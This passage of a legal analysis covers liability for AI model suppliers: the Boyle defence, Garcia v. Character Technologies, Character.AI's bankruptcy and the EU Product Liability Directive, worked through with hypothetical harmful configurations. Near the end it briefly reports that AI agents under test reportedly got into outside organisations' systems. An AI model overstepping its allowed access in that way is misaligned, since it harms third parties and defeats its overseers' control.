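Holding the supplier liable is also difficult. A supplier is complicit in a war crime only if it at least knew that it was helping to commit one, and the seller of a general model will rarely know about a particular strike. Courts have also applied the combat exclusion to civil claims against suppliers. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter. Victims' families sued the government and the companies behind the ship's air defence system, and in *Koohi v. United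 States* (1992) a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. How far that protection extends to other contractors, and to work further from combat, is disputed.

### Whether "all lawful uses" protects the supplier

Suppliers to the American military have another defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned when his aircraft crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the court held that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

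- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the government often has to trade safety against military performance and is immune from suit over such choices. If people could sue the manufacturer instead, the manufacturer would raise its prices, and the government would end up paying for the decisions its immunity protects.

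A supplier that only accepts "all lawful uses" would probably fail the first condition, because the phrase describes what the customer may do with the model, not how the model should work. In the court's own example, an official orders stock helicopters by model number and they happen to have outward-opening hatches. The government has shown no particular interest in that kind of hatch, so the defence does not apply. Licensing a general model off the shelf looks much the same.

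Claude Gov might do better, because Anthropic made it for national security customers and the department evaluated each version. But testing a finished product does not show that officials considered and approved the feature that later caused harm. The supplier would want records showing that officials actually made such a decision, for example to accept more errors so that the model would refuse less often.

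It is hard to judge whether a model conforms to a contract for "all lawful uses", because the phrase gives no number to compare the model with. Suppose the contract instead required a model that misstates no more than 2 in every 100 reports in an agreed test, and the department knowingly accepted that rate. A single misstatement in use would then be consistent with the specification, and the supplier could rely on the department's decision to tolerate it.

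Anthropic is unusually well placed to meet the warning condition, because it told the department repeatedly, in writing, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A supplier that suspected the same of its own model but signed without comment could lose the defence for that reason alone. The dispute may have made suppliers more tempted to stay silent, since Michael, in the memorandum, treated Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company.

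A supplier that failed the *Boyle* test would be liable only if the injured person showed that the model was defective or the supplier careless, that this caused the harm, and that the combat exclusion did not block the claim. If the department's own prompt or data caused the error, the supplier could blame the configuration and would not need the *Boyle* defence. The supplier could also argue that it never authorised an unlawful strike, because it permitted only lawful uses, but that would not excuse a defect in the model.

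### Military systems under the AI Act

European regulators could not fill this gap with the AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation involved is an army or a private company. The exclusion covers ChatBIT and Defense Llama, and it would apply here too. The reasons given in the Act's preamble are that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

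Because the exclusion contains the word "exclusively", a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act, although its military use does not. If Anthropic sold Claude to an army, it would still have its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model that it offers to everyone else in Europe. If a police force borrows an army's analysis system to monitor a demonstration, that use falls under the Act, and the police must make sure the system complies, even if nobody has changed the software.

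## Character.AI, Google and the liability of a model supplier in US courts

A company that supplies a civilian chatbot cannot use the combat exclusion or the *Boyle* defence, so American courts judge it under ordinary injury law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that February, aged 14. He had spent ten months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and others. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) describes the case as one of the first in the US against an AI company for allegedly failing to protect children from psychological harm. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which she accused of supplying the underlying technology.

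### Who trained, ran and configured the chatbots

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) could go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore describes events as Garcia alleged them, and no trial ever tested those allegations.

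In Garcia's account, Shazeer and De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, as engineers at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to keep developing the technology. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later, with a model that Garcia alleged "was invented and initially built at Google". From May 2023 Google supplied cloud computing, including specialised chips. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders.

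Character Technologies trained the model and ran every conversation. It offered its own Characters, and users could also create and share their own by entering a name, a description and a definition. The definition works much like a short system prompt, so users who created Characters wrote part of the configuration p, and the company controlled the rest of p and the weights θ. Garcia alleged that even these custom Characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

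Conway did not say who had written the Characters that Sewell talked to most, and none of her rulings depended on it. That seems right for a hosted service, because the company provided the tool for writing Characters and could have blocked any of them.

### What the court decided on each claim

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective product | Went ahead | The app is a product as far as the alleged defects lie in its design |
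| Failure to warn | Went ahead | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Negligence | Went ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence through breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for under-16s | Went ahead | Neither side had properly argued whether the conversations fell under that law |
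| Deceptive trade practices | Went ahead | Many Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Went ahead | The defendants allegedly gained subscription fees and Sewell's personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and nobody had directed the conduct at Garcia herself |
| Google's liability as maker of a component | Went ahead | Google allegedly contributed technology and helped to build it into the app |
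| Google's liability for aiding and abetting | Went ahead | Google allegedly knew of the dangers and gave substantial help |

The defendants argued that strict liability could not apply because the app was a service. American courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court would not apply strict liability to video games and films that had allegedly led a customer to kill. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product because the injured man claimed that the app had distracted a driver, not that it contained a harmful idea.

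Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. Some allegations concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design, namely that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave Characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Product liability covers only the design allegations, though Conway accepted that the design had made the harmful conversations possible.

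The line between design and expression is hard to apply to a configured model. A missing age check is plainly design, and a fictional backstory that a user typed in looks like expression. A Character's habit of stuttering when nervous could come from training, the company's instructions or a user's definition, and Conway counted such mannerisms as design without asking where they came from. A later defendant could argue that a persona written by a user is an idea inside the app. It might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post, which Conway did not discuss. But the user supplies only the persona, and the company's model writes the replies.

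### Why the free-speech defence did not end the case

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway let Character.AI assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of its customers. But the company also had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. It compared the chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what the chatbots had in common with them. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

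She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about content moderation. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular message carries out its owner's expressive choice. Barrett then asked whether the same is true if the owner tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool work out what is hateful.

If courts adopt that distinction, an operator that writes detailed rules would find it easier to claim free speech protection than one that writes vague rules, but harder to blame the model. The exiles' newspaper made the choices itself when it wrote precise rules for its forum, while a platform that gives the same model a one-line instruction leaves most of them to the model. But Barrett only raised the question, and she was writing for herself, not for the court.

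FIRE, a free-speech group, criticises the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calling the analysis cursory and pointing out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Conway accepted that listeners have rights of their own, quoting Justice Scalia's remark that the Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not "speakers", but she then looked for a human who had made an expressive choice. If listeners' rights don't depend on the speaker, it is not obvious why that human matters. Even if a court found that the output was speech, a complaint about missing age checks might survive.

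### Google as the maker of a component

The maker of a part does not have to pay for every fault in the finished product. Conway took the rule from a Florida appeal decision based on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. A component maker is liable in either of two situations:

- the component was itself defective, and it caused the harm;
- the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

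Garcia would have lost this claim if she had alleged only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly. Conway cited a case in which the court refused to treat a company's drug label as a component it had supplied to the generic drug makers that copied it. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes a training method probably does not supply a component to everyone who uses it. Publishing weights is different because the weights themselves go into the product.

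But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway found these allegations enough for substantial participation. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

The ruling is weakest where it infers integration from the supply of chips. Renting out computing power helps to run a model, but it doesn't show that the supplier shaped the model's behaviour. Conway herself cited *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a firm that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn had not substantially participated in the integration, because most parts are designed to work within a finished product. To win at trial, Garcia would probably have needed evidence of what Google's engineers did for the app.

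The aiding and abetting claim required that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Google's staff had researched the dangers of LaMDA, and Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She also distinguished Google's tailored cloud services from Twitter's services in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that a platform open to everyone had not aided the Islamic State by letting its supporters post. An ordinary model supplier is more like Twitter, because it sells the same access to thousands of customers and may never see a particular prompt. Its legal position would be worse if it kept serving a customer after learning what the customer's prompt did.

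Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the app's digital infrastructure. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. The ruling gave Garcia a chance to prove otherwise, but the facts are unusual because few suppliers are so close to a customer. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how Character.AI began inside Google, left, and then partly returned.

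### A sound model with a harmful configuration

Suppose a start-up builds a companion app on another company's general model. The start-up instructs the model, in its system prompt, to keep users talking as long as possible and discourage them from confiding in anyone else. The model does as instructed, and a teenager comes to harm. The start-up is the obvious defendant because it made the finished product and wrote the instruction. The model developer's liability depends on what it built and how much it helped the start-up.

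| What the developer did | Likely position under the component rule |
|---|---|
| Published open weights and never dealt with the start-up | Liable only if the model itself is defective |
| Sold standard access, with general documentation and support | Probably the same, because technical advice about a component is not by itself substantial participation |
| Sent engineers to adapt the model and prompt to the app | May be liable for the way the parts work together, even if the model is sound |
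| Trained a model that fosters dependence under ordinary prompts too | May be liable for a defective component, even if it gave no help |

US courts have not settled whether a model is defective because it obeys such a prompt. A developer would argue that a general model is like steel or flour, useful because buyers can make many things from it, and that the only fault was the start-up's instruction. An injured person would answer that the developer could have foreseen companion apps for lonely teenagers, and could have trained the model to refuse or given its own baseline rules priority over the customer's prompt.

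In Florida, *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) gives the injured person some help. The state's supreme court held that a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that the claimant need not prove a safer design existed. The court applied this test to Union Carbide even though the company had supplied only an ingredient, asbestos, to manufacturers of building materials. A chatbot user, however, has expectations about the app and may never have heard of the model inside it.

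Many other states do require proof of a safer alternative design, and the swap test could supply evidence of one. If a rival model refuses the start-up's prompt or directs a distressed user to help, a safer design was possible. If every comparable model obeys the prompt, the developer has a better defence, though a whole industry can make the same mistake.

*Aubin* also allows a supplier to rely on its customer to pass on a warning, if that reliance is reasonable. A developer that clearly told the start-up not to offer the model to minors as a companion would be in a better position than one with a general clause in its usage policy. The developer would lose much of that advantage if it knew the start-up was ignoring the warning.

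The developer may have a better defence if the start-up fine-tuned the model than if it prompted it. Florida's strict liability rule covers products that reach the consumer without substantial change, so if the start-up retrained the model to remove its refusals, the developer can argue that the defective component is not the one it supplied. It can't argue this if the start-up only wrote a prompt. Under Conway's negligence ruling, a defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Open-weight developers can argue that they don't control copies already downloaded, although they did control what they released.

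A US court has also allowed a claim against an AI supplier on grounds other than product liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accused a supplier of hiring software of discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. He alleged that the software took part in deciding whom to reject, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria. On that reasoning, a supplier faces less legal risk if its model mechanically follows a customer's rules than if the model fills gaps in them with its own judgment. The ruling was preliminary and concerned employment discrimination, not physical injury.

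### What the settlement left undecided

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The agreement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled other families' suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and none of the court documents disclosed the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case.

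Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google had supplied any part of it. No appeals court reviewed Conway's treatment of free speech or of component makers. Other judges may find her order persuasive but do not have to follow it, even in the same district. The settlement is poor evidence that Google expected to lose, since a company may pay to avoid a public trial and having to disclose internal documents.

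### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

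The lawsuits were probably not the main cause, since the company would have lost money even without legal bills. Bot Mutiny also cites figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

To save money, Character Technologies had also stopped developing its own foundation models and started fine-tuning open-weight ones. Someone harmed by a recent version of the app might therefore sue the developer of the open-weight model as the component maker. Unless that developer had worked on the app, the claimant would have to show that the model was defective before Character Technologies fine-tuned it.

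A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, though usually not against other defendants such as Google. People with injury claims are normally paid after secured creditors and the costs of the bankruptcy. It is unclear whether the families who settled in January had received their money by October. If Character Technologies still owed them money, they may have to claim it alongside its other creditors.

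Character.AI may not have enough money to pay everyone with a claim against it. After an auction on 1 December, the company chose Smirks and Pangs as the buyer for its app, brand and models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values that bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The cash from both deals totals $44.7 million, which is less than the reported debts even before the bankruptcy lawyers are paid. Insurance might cover some injury claims.

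Claimants may not be able to pursue the buyer instead. The court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware has read this power broadly, holding in 2003 that American Airlines had bought the assets of the bankrupt airline TWA free of employees' discrimination claims. But in 2016 another appeals court let some owners of General Motors cars sue the company's buyer because they had not had proper notice of the sale. Smirks and Pangs would still be liable for any harm it causes by running the app. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, so the terms are not final.

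The sale could also affect the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject it because it included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them. The company has since promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but an injured child's lawyer would need the conversation, the Character's definition and the right version of the model to find out whether the weights or the configuration caused the harm. Someone would have to preserve all three during the sale.

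Google can still pay, but a claimant who wins against a solvent supplier may not recover the full damages from it. Florida has largely abolished joint liability for negligence and defective products, so each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury awarded $10 million and put 80% of the blame on a bankrupt app maker and 20% on its model supplier, the supplier would owe $2 million, and most of the other $8 million might never be paid. Some states would make the supplier pay the full amount. The risk that deployers cannot pay is also an argument for placing more of the liability on developers.

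## The EU Product Liability Directive applied to a reconfigured model

In Florida an injured person may collect only a solvent supplier's share of the damages, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets the person claim the full amount from any liable company. The directive imposes strict liability for defective products, so a manufacturer has to pay for the harm even if it was careful. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, which is one day earlier than the date given before a correction in May. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. A model released in 2025 therefore probably stays under the old rules, while a health app that another firm builds on it in 2027 comes under the new ones.

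The Directive works through national laws, which member states have until 9 December to pass. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Sweden's law is due to take effect late, on 1 January 2027, under the proposal described in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

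If a state is late in writing the Directive into national law, an injured person cannot rely on the Directive itself against a company. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the Directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### When software is defective

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product (Article 4(1)). Its preamble adds that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer (recital 13).

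Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what one user hoped for. They must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe (recital 31), so a notice under every answer saying that a chatbot is not a doctor does little to protect its maker from liability.

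Recital 13 also states that information is not a product, so a chatbot company could argue that its wrong answers are just information. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column in the Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. But a newspaper prints what somebody wrote, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from running the software, and the recital expressly mentions damage that software causes "through its execution". A person injured by a chatbot's answer probably has the better argument, though no court has yet ruled on the question under the new Directive.

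### A health adviser that stops recommending doctors

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight general model to attract customers to its paid services. A software firm, the builder, uses the model in a health adviser and writes a system prompt instructing it to urge users to see a doctor if their symptoms could be serious. A clinic chain licenses the adviser and runs it on its own servers for its patients. Because its appointments are full, the chain replaces that instruction with one to suggest home treatment and not to recommend appointments. The chain's contract forbids changes to the safety instructions, and the chain does not tell the builder about the change.

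A patient describes a swollen, painful calf a week after a knee operation. The adviser recommends rest and painkillers. Two days later a blood clot travels from the patient's leg to the lungs and causes lasting damage.

The reconfigured adviser is very likely defective. A swollen calf soon after surgery is a well-known sign of a clot, and the public can expect a clinic's health adviser to treat it as urgent. Article 7(2)(i) also directs courts to consider whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage has failed to do so. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and an adviser that screens symptoms is also partly meant to prevent damage.

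### What the patient has to prove

Under Article 10(1), the patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The patient has medical records and perhaps a screenshot, but has never seen the system prompt. Under Article 9, once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That evidence would include both versions of the prompt, the record of who changed it, the model version and any test results. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can make the defendant compile its records into a new document that a non-expert can understand. The defendant can also request evidence, such as the rest of the patient's conversation.

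Article 9 covers only evidence that the parties hold, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the clinic chain, the patient may be unable to obtain the developer's training records.

Article 10(2) then presumes that the product is defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
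- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The clinic chain therefore gains nothing by hiding the prompt. The second presumption could also apply. Software that assesses a patient's symptoms is usually a medical device under EU law, and the chain probably did not check that its altered version still met the rules for such devices.

An expert could run the swap test on the two prompts. If the adviser recommended urgent care in 48 of 50 runs with the builder's prompt but in 2 of 50 with the clinic chain's, that would show that the chain's prompt caused the bad advice. The patient must still link the advice to the injury, and the chain might claim that the patient would have stayed at home anyway. Under Article 10(3), a court presumes this link if the damage is typical of the defect, such as an untreated clot when an adviser misses the signs of one.

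Article 10(4) adds a presumption for patients who face "excessive difficulties" with proof despite the disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity. They then only have to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The European Union gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example, which the patient does not have to explain. The presumption matters less when the fault is in a prompt, which a judge can read, than when it is in billions of weights. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

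### Each company's best defence

The developer made a component, which Article 4(4) defines as any item, "tangible or intangible", that becomes part of a product or connects to it. The word "intangible" makes it harder for the developer to argue that a file of weights is only data. Under Article 8(1)(b), the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and makes the whole product defective.

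The developer's best defence is that the fault lay in the clinic chain's instruction rather than the model, and the 48 good answers out of 50 support this. Article 11(1)(f), which is close to the American rule on components, provides a similar defence for a component maker that can prove the fault lies in the finished product's design. The patient could reply that the public expects a model to mention a medical emergency whatever its instructions, and could show that rival models did so under the same prompt. That evidence would help but would not be enough by itself, because under Article 7(3) a product is not defective just because a better one exists.

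If the developer is outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) also makes its EU importer or authorised representative liable. An open-weight developer may have neither, since anyone can download the file and the AI Act exempts many open-source developers from appointing a representative. The patient might then have to sue abroad.

The builder is the manufacturer of the original adviser and is liable under Article 8(1) for the adviser's defects, including those of the model inside it. The builder's best defence is in Article 11(1)(c), which requires it to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the adviser. The original prompt and the test results are good evidence of that.

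Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a substantial modification, within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes or consents to a change, or if it can supply updates. The builder did not consent to the new instruction, but it could presumably still send the clinic chain an update. On a literal reading, the builder therefore kept control of the adviser and could be liable for a change it had forbidden and knew nothing about. A court would more likely look for consent to the change itself, though the text does not make this certain.

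The builder is in a weaker position if anyone at a clinic could delete the safety instruction from a text box. The patient could then argue that the adviser was defective from the start because it was too easy to make unsafe. Under Article 13(1), the builder's liability would not be reduced just because a third party's conduct also contributed to the harm.

The clinic chain would normally be a user of the adviser, not its manufacturer. Article 8(2) changes that for anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available or puts it into service. Article 4(18) adopts the test in the relevant safety rules, such as the AI Act's for high-risk systems. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

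- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Editing one sentence of the adviser's instructions can meet both conditions. After the edit, the adviser tells people with dangerous symptoms to stay at home, when it used to send them to a doctor. Recital 40 applies the same principles to software changes as to other changes, and Article 4(18) does not require a change to the model's weights.

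The chain's best defence is that Article 8(2) does not apply, because the builder could still update the adviser and so never lost control of it. If courts accepted this argument, Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to modern software, which is a good reason to expect them to reject it.

The chain could also argue that it provided medical care, not a product. In *Dutrueux* (2011), where a faulty heated mattress burned a boy during surgery, the Court of Justice held that the old directive did not govern the liability of a hospital that only used somebody else's defective equipment. The clinic chain's position is different because it changed the model it used. Even if the defence succeeded, the patient could still sue the chain for negligence under national law, which Article 2(4) preserves. A deliberate decision to stop recommending doctors would be strong evidence of negligence.

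The clinic chain therefore probably pays all the damages in the original case. If the builder were also liable, for leaving the safety instruction unprotected, Article 12(1) would make the builder and the chain jointly liable. A patient with €500,000 in damages could collect the full amount from the builder, even if the builder was only 20% to blame. The builder could then try to recover €400,000 from the chain under Article 14, but would bear that loss if the chain was bankrupt. A company's liability can be lower if the patient was also at fault, for example by ignoring a nurse's advice to go to hospital.

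Contracts do not affect what the patient can claim, because Article 15 bars companies from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person. The "as is" disclaimer in Apache 2.0 therefore has no effect on the patient's claim, though it may still affect claims between the companies. Article 12(2) lets a small software firm and the company using its component agree that the company will not seek repayment from the firm.

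### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows who would probably be liable under the Directive if one fact in the case were different.

| Change to the case | Developer | Builder | Clinic chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No, if it protected the safety instruction adequately | Yes |
| The developer released the model free, outside any commercial activity | No, because the Directive does not apply to it | As before | Yes |
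| The fault was in the weights | Yes, if the model itself is defective | Yes | No |
| The builder offered the harmful setting as an option | No | Yes | No, unless it offers the adviser under its own name |

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for research would normally qualify, and putting the file on an open repository does not by itself make the release commercial. The exclusion changes little in the original case, since the developer had a good defence anyway. It matters more if the free model is the faulty part. Under Recital 15, the builder is then liable for the model's defects and cannot recover the money from its developer under the Directive.

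Giving a model away does not by itself qualify it for the exclusion, because Article 4(7) covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. Januschewsky, a small-business owner about to release an app, thinks that the business context matters more than the price. That seems right, and a court could well find that the Directive applies to Meta and Google because they have commercial reasons for giving away Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4. Recital 14 describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Llama's licence probably does not meet that description because of its restrictions. It is unclear whether weights count as openly shared source code if the developer keeps the training code and data secret.

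In the third version, the model misses the clot under the builder's original prompt as well. The clinic chain can use Article 11(1)(g), which protects a modifier if the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. The builder is liable because a manufacturer is responsible for the components it chose. The developer could argue that nobody should expect a general model to be fit for medical use, and this would be its best defence if its documents clearly ruled it out.

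The developer could also invoke Article 11(1)(e), which exempts it from liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak because researchers have known for years that language models give wrong medical advice, and Finland does not allow it. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour is liable when that behaviour causes harm.

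A proven fault in the weights could affect many other cases. Under Recital 30, a court may treat a product as defective without separate testing if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a weight file are more alike than any two pacemakers. However, another builder's prompt or filter might prevent the fault from appearing, so a court should be careful about extending this rule from the model to the whole product.

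In the last version, the builder's settings page includes a switch labelled "reduce referrals", and the clinic chain turns it on. The builder foresaw the change and consented to it, so the chain did not modify the adviser outside the builder's control. The builder also cannot claim that the defect arose later, because it supplied the switch. If the chain presents the adviser as its own product, Article 4(10) makes it a manufacturer anyway. Otherwise the patient can sue the chain only under national law, for choosing the setting carelessly. Recital 18 gives builders some protection, because merely making it technically possible to connect another component does not count as consent to it. A court might treat an editable prompt the same way, but a labelled switch does more than make a change technically possible.

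### Harms the Directive does not cover

Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and to damage to property or data not used professionally. Only natural persons can claim. Recital 24 states that discrimination, invasion of privacy and pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or damage) do not by themselves create liability.

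Organisations with opposed doctrines mostly disagree about what people may say, learn or obtain, so most of the harm from configuring a model to follow one of those doctrines falls outside Article 6. When the culture ministry's system deletes the docker's post, the docker loses a chance to speak, which the article does not cover. The post is also data, but under recital 20 there is no loss if its owner can restore it for free, and a filter that deletes what its policy forbids is not obviously unsafe. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects for taking parental leave suffers discrimination and loses wages, and the article covers neither. If a platform's filter blocks the exiles' newspaper, the newspaper's loss is purely financial, and only natural persons can claim. A woman whose photograph somebody turns into a nude could claim only if she develops a recognised psychological illness, and then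 only from a company responsible for a defective product.

Some of these people have remedies under other EU laws. Data protection law provides for compensation, and in employment cases equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. But the Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions do not apply to those claims.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

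The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to fill part of this gap. It would have applied to national-law claims for harm caused by someone's fault, including kinds of harm that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The rejected applicant would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

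In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (ITPro, *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). Supporters blamed pressure from the technology industry, and Axel Voss, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, warned of a "Wild West" (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). Voss's own centre-right group, however, was among those that rejected the proposal in another committee. That July a study for the Parliament found both the proposal and the Product Liability Directive insufficient and called for strict liability for high-risk AI (summarised in Inside Privacy, *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*). In December the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Fault-based claims therefore depend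 on each member state's law (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

The argument over AI liability resumed in 2026 after AI agents under test reportedly got into outside organisations' systems. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a parliamentary debate on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home and wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove.

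Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, that parts of it are not yet in force, and that European developers are falling behind. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but national governments had been reluctant. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Síkela also said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive cover some aspects of liability.

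From 9 December, EU law treats defective software that injures someone much like a defective charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. Her point about testing is stronger, because Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer from liability for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, which would exclude many experiments. Companies also cannot claim under the Directive, and one reported victim this summer was a company, Hugging Face.

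Kokalari's argument for waiting also has some merit, since nobody knows how courts will apply rules that have not yet taken effect. But even if those rules work perfectly, they will not compensate a person who loses savings by following an AI system's financial advice.

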